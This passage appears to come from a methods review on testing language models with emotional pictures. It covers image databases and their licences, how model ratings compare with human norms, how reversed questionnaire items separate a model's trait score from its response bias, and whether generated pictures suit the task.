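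Changing the people in a picture may not be enough to adapt it to another culture. In the LAI-GAI studies, pictures adapted to the viewer's own region produced only slightly more of the intended emotion than pictures adapted to other regions (4.70 against 4.61 out of 7). Behnke and colleagues warn that a picture's basic idea may be unacceptable in some places, and give pets as an example. In those places, the picture of the puppy in the coffee pot might be a poor positive distractor even if the breed were changed.

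Current evidence suggests that a model can't supply the missing norms for another group, so experimenters who need norms for Iranians or conservatives still have to collect ratings from people in those groups. Nowicki and colleagues gave two models the age, gender and country of each person who had rated the LAI-GAI pictures, and asked the models to predict that person's ratings. The extra information generally made the predictions worse. Adding the person's mood at the start of the study improved predictions of arousal, but the effects on other scales were small and inconsistent.

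### What does a model's rating measure?

Some human ratings record a judgement of the image, and others record the viewer's own feeling. In the original NAPS study, people rated valence by completing the sentence "You are judging this image as…" and arousal by completing "Confronted with this image, you are feeling…". A model can judge an image without having feelings, but to rate arousal it has to guess what a person would feel or pretend to be a person. This might make arousal harder for models to rate on NAPS.

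The available scales also limit what people can report. Nowicki and colleagues mention an IAPS picture of two nude men that people rated high for surprise. They suspect that raters found the setting unexpected and that the scales offered no better label, such as sexual arousal. A model that rates this picture low for surprise may still have interpreted it correctly.

A model's answer may also have little to do with the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality questionnaires and tests of risk-taking to 56 models. They wanted to know whether the models' scores differed because of traits such as anxiety or only because of a tendency to choose high or low numbers.

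Good questionnaires can separate the two because they include reversed items. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who tends to choose high numbers will agree with both. If θ is the respondent's trait, *b* is their bias towards high numbers and *m* is the midpoint of the scale, their average answers should be:

ordinary items: *F* = θ + *b*

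reversed items: *R* = 2*m* − θ + *b*

Solving for the trait and the bias gives:

θ = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

If a model averages 4.2 on the ordinary anxiety items and 3.8 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5, its trait score is 3.2, close to the midpoint, and its bias is 1.0. The same model would look very anxious on a questionnaire with only ordinary items.

Among 20,993 people, those who scored high on ordinary items tended to score low on reversed ones, with correlations from −.69 to −.82 across five personality traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from .61 to .81. Meyer and colleagues convert each correlation ρ into the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

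share due to bias = (1 + ρ)/2

The result is 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive without those models.

The bias can also make a bad measurement look good. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, the models' answers were highly consistent, which psychologists usually take as a sign that the items measure a single trait. When half the items were reversed, the consistency fell to about zero. Tasks in which models chose between lotteries had the same problem, because some models preferred a label or position regardless of what the lottery offered.

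Larger models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones on average, but still more biased than the average person. Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk-taking, so moral questions might give different results. They also treated each model as one respondent with fixed answers.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, which appeared three months later, is more favourable to questionnaires. It found that repeated testing gives stable results that differ between models, and concluded that the profiles are "neither arbitrary prompt artefacts nor prompt invariant". Both studies could be right, because Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was stable, so a model could have a recognisable profile that comes mostly from its response habits. The later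 study also treats the validity of human questionnaires for models as provisional and does not claim to measure a personality.

This problem affects a distractor test less than a personality test because a distractor test compares the same model's answers with and without the story. A bias cancels out only if it is the same in both cases. The story could change the bias, for instance by making the model more likely to choose answer A, and swapping the order of the answers only partly corrects for that.

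After unpleasant stories, Qwen3 mostly blamed the other party in the r/AITA posts. To test whether it was judging the facts, experimenters could retell each conflict from the other person's side, keeping the facts the same. If it was, it should blame the same person in both versions, and its verdict should switch from "the other party" to "the writer". If it answers "the other party" both times, it is probably favouring the narrator or that label.

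The same approach works for a manipulation check. A model could rate each photograph twice, once with 7 meaning very positive and once with 7 meaning very negative. If it rates the photograph of garbage 3 on the first scale and 4 on the second, the formulas above give a valence of 3.5 and a bias of −0.5. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for half the items as an easy way to separate trait from bias, but they haven't tested this. They found that reversing the scale for every item doesn't solve the problem.

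### Does the licence allow it?

IAPS users agree not to place the pictures "on any internet or computer-accessible websites", according to Kurdi and colleagues. It is unclear whether this rules out sending a picture privately to a company's model, which copies it to the company's computers without publishing it. The Psychonomic Society's article also lists a ban on sharing the pictures, and an upload could count as sharing.

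Nowicki and colleagues sent IAPS pictures to OpenAI's and Google's models through their APIs. They don't discuss in the main text of their paper whether the IAPS terms allow this, so their doing so isn't proof of permission. They ran the open models on their own hardware, which avoids the problem because the pictures stay in the laboratory. Both models that received photographs in the moral distractor test, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-VL 4B, are open, so researchers could repeat that test with IAPS pictures on their own hardware. To test a proprietary model, they should get written permission or use another database.

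If a company trains on the pictures its users send, uploading a private set may also put it in the next model's training data. Experimenters should check the company's rules on storage and training before the first upload.

A company that wants to test its own product may also need permission to use other databases, such as SMID, which has a non-commercial licence, and IDEST, which is free for academic research. The licence terms for NAPS are unclear. Romeo and Testolin printed three of its pictures with the creators' permission, which they would not have needed under the licence that Behnke and colleagues list.

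### Would newly generated pictures be better?

Generated pictures can solve the licensing problem and, for a while, the exposure problem. They also seem to evoke emotional responses in people. *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures* measured pupil size and brain activity in 109 people as they viewed pictures from IAPS and other sources, along with AI-generated counterparts. In both sets, emotional pictures produced stronger responses than neutral ones.

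LAI-GAI is the obvious ready-made choice, but it will soon end up in models' training data. The pictures, ratings and text prompts are public, and Behnke's *Library of AI‑Generated Affective Images (LAI‑GAI)* lists training machine learning models among the suitable uses. A model trained on the library could learn which picture goes with which emotion.

The positive and negative pictures in the generated set may also differ in emotional strength. The generated pictures were rated more amusing than pictures from older databases (5.08 against 4.53 out of 7) but less disgusting (5.10 against 5.39). An experimenter who picks distractors by category could end up with strong positive pictures and weak negative ones, and wrongly conclude that unpleasant pictures don't easily distract the model. Choosing pictures by their ratings avoids this problem.

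Generated pictures can contain mistakes that distract a model for reasons unrelated to emotion. Behnke and colleagues had trouble with badly drawn hands, garbled writing and details that didn't fit together, such as dirty hands with a clean shirt. Nearly all the faces in their pictures were also attractive. A model might also recognise that a picture is generated and treat the scene as fictional.

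ChatGPT also wrote many of the descriptions from which the pictures were made, so OpenAI's models might find the pictures unusually easy to interpret. There is no sign of this in the results so far. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with people's at .81 on average across all the LAI-GAI scales, compared with .82 for the seven models together.

For the mild distractors that moral tests use, experimenters could avoid most of these problems by taking their own photographs. Garbage, walls and gardens are easy to find, and the photographer owns the pictures. People in the LAI-GAI studies rated 24 to 36 pictures each, so 70 people could each rate all 30 pictures in a set in one session, for about £280 before fees. The experimenters could keep the photographs private during testing, publish them with the results, and take new ones for the next generation of models.
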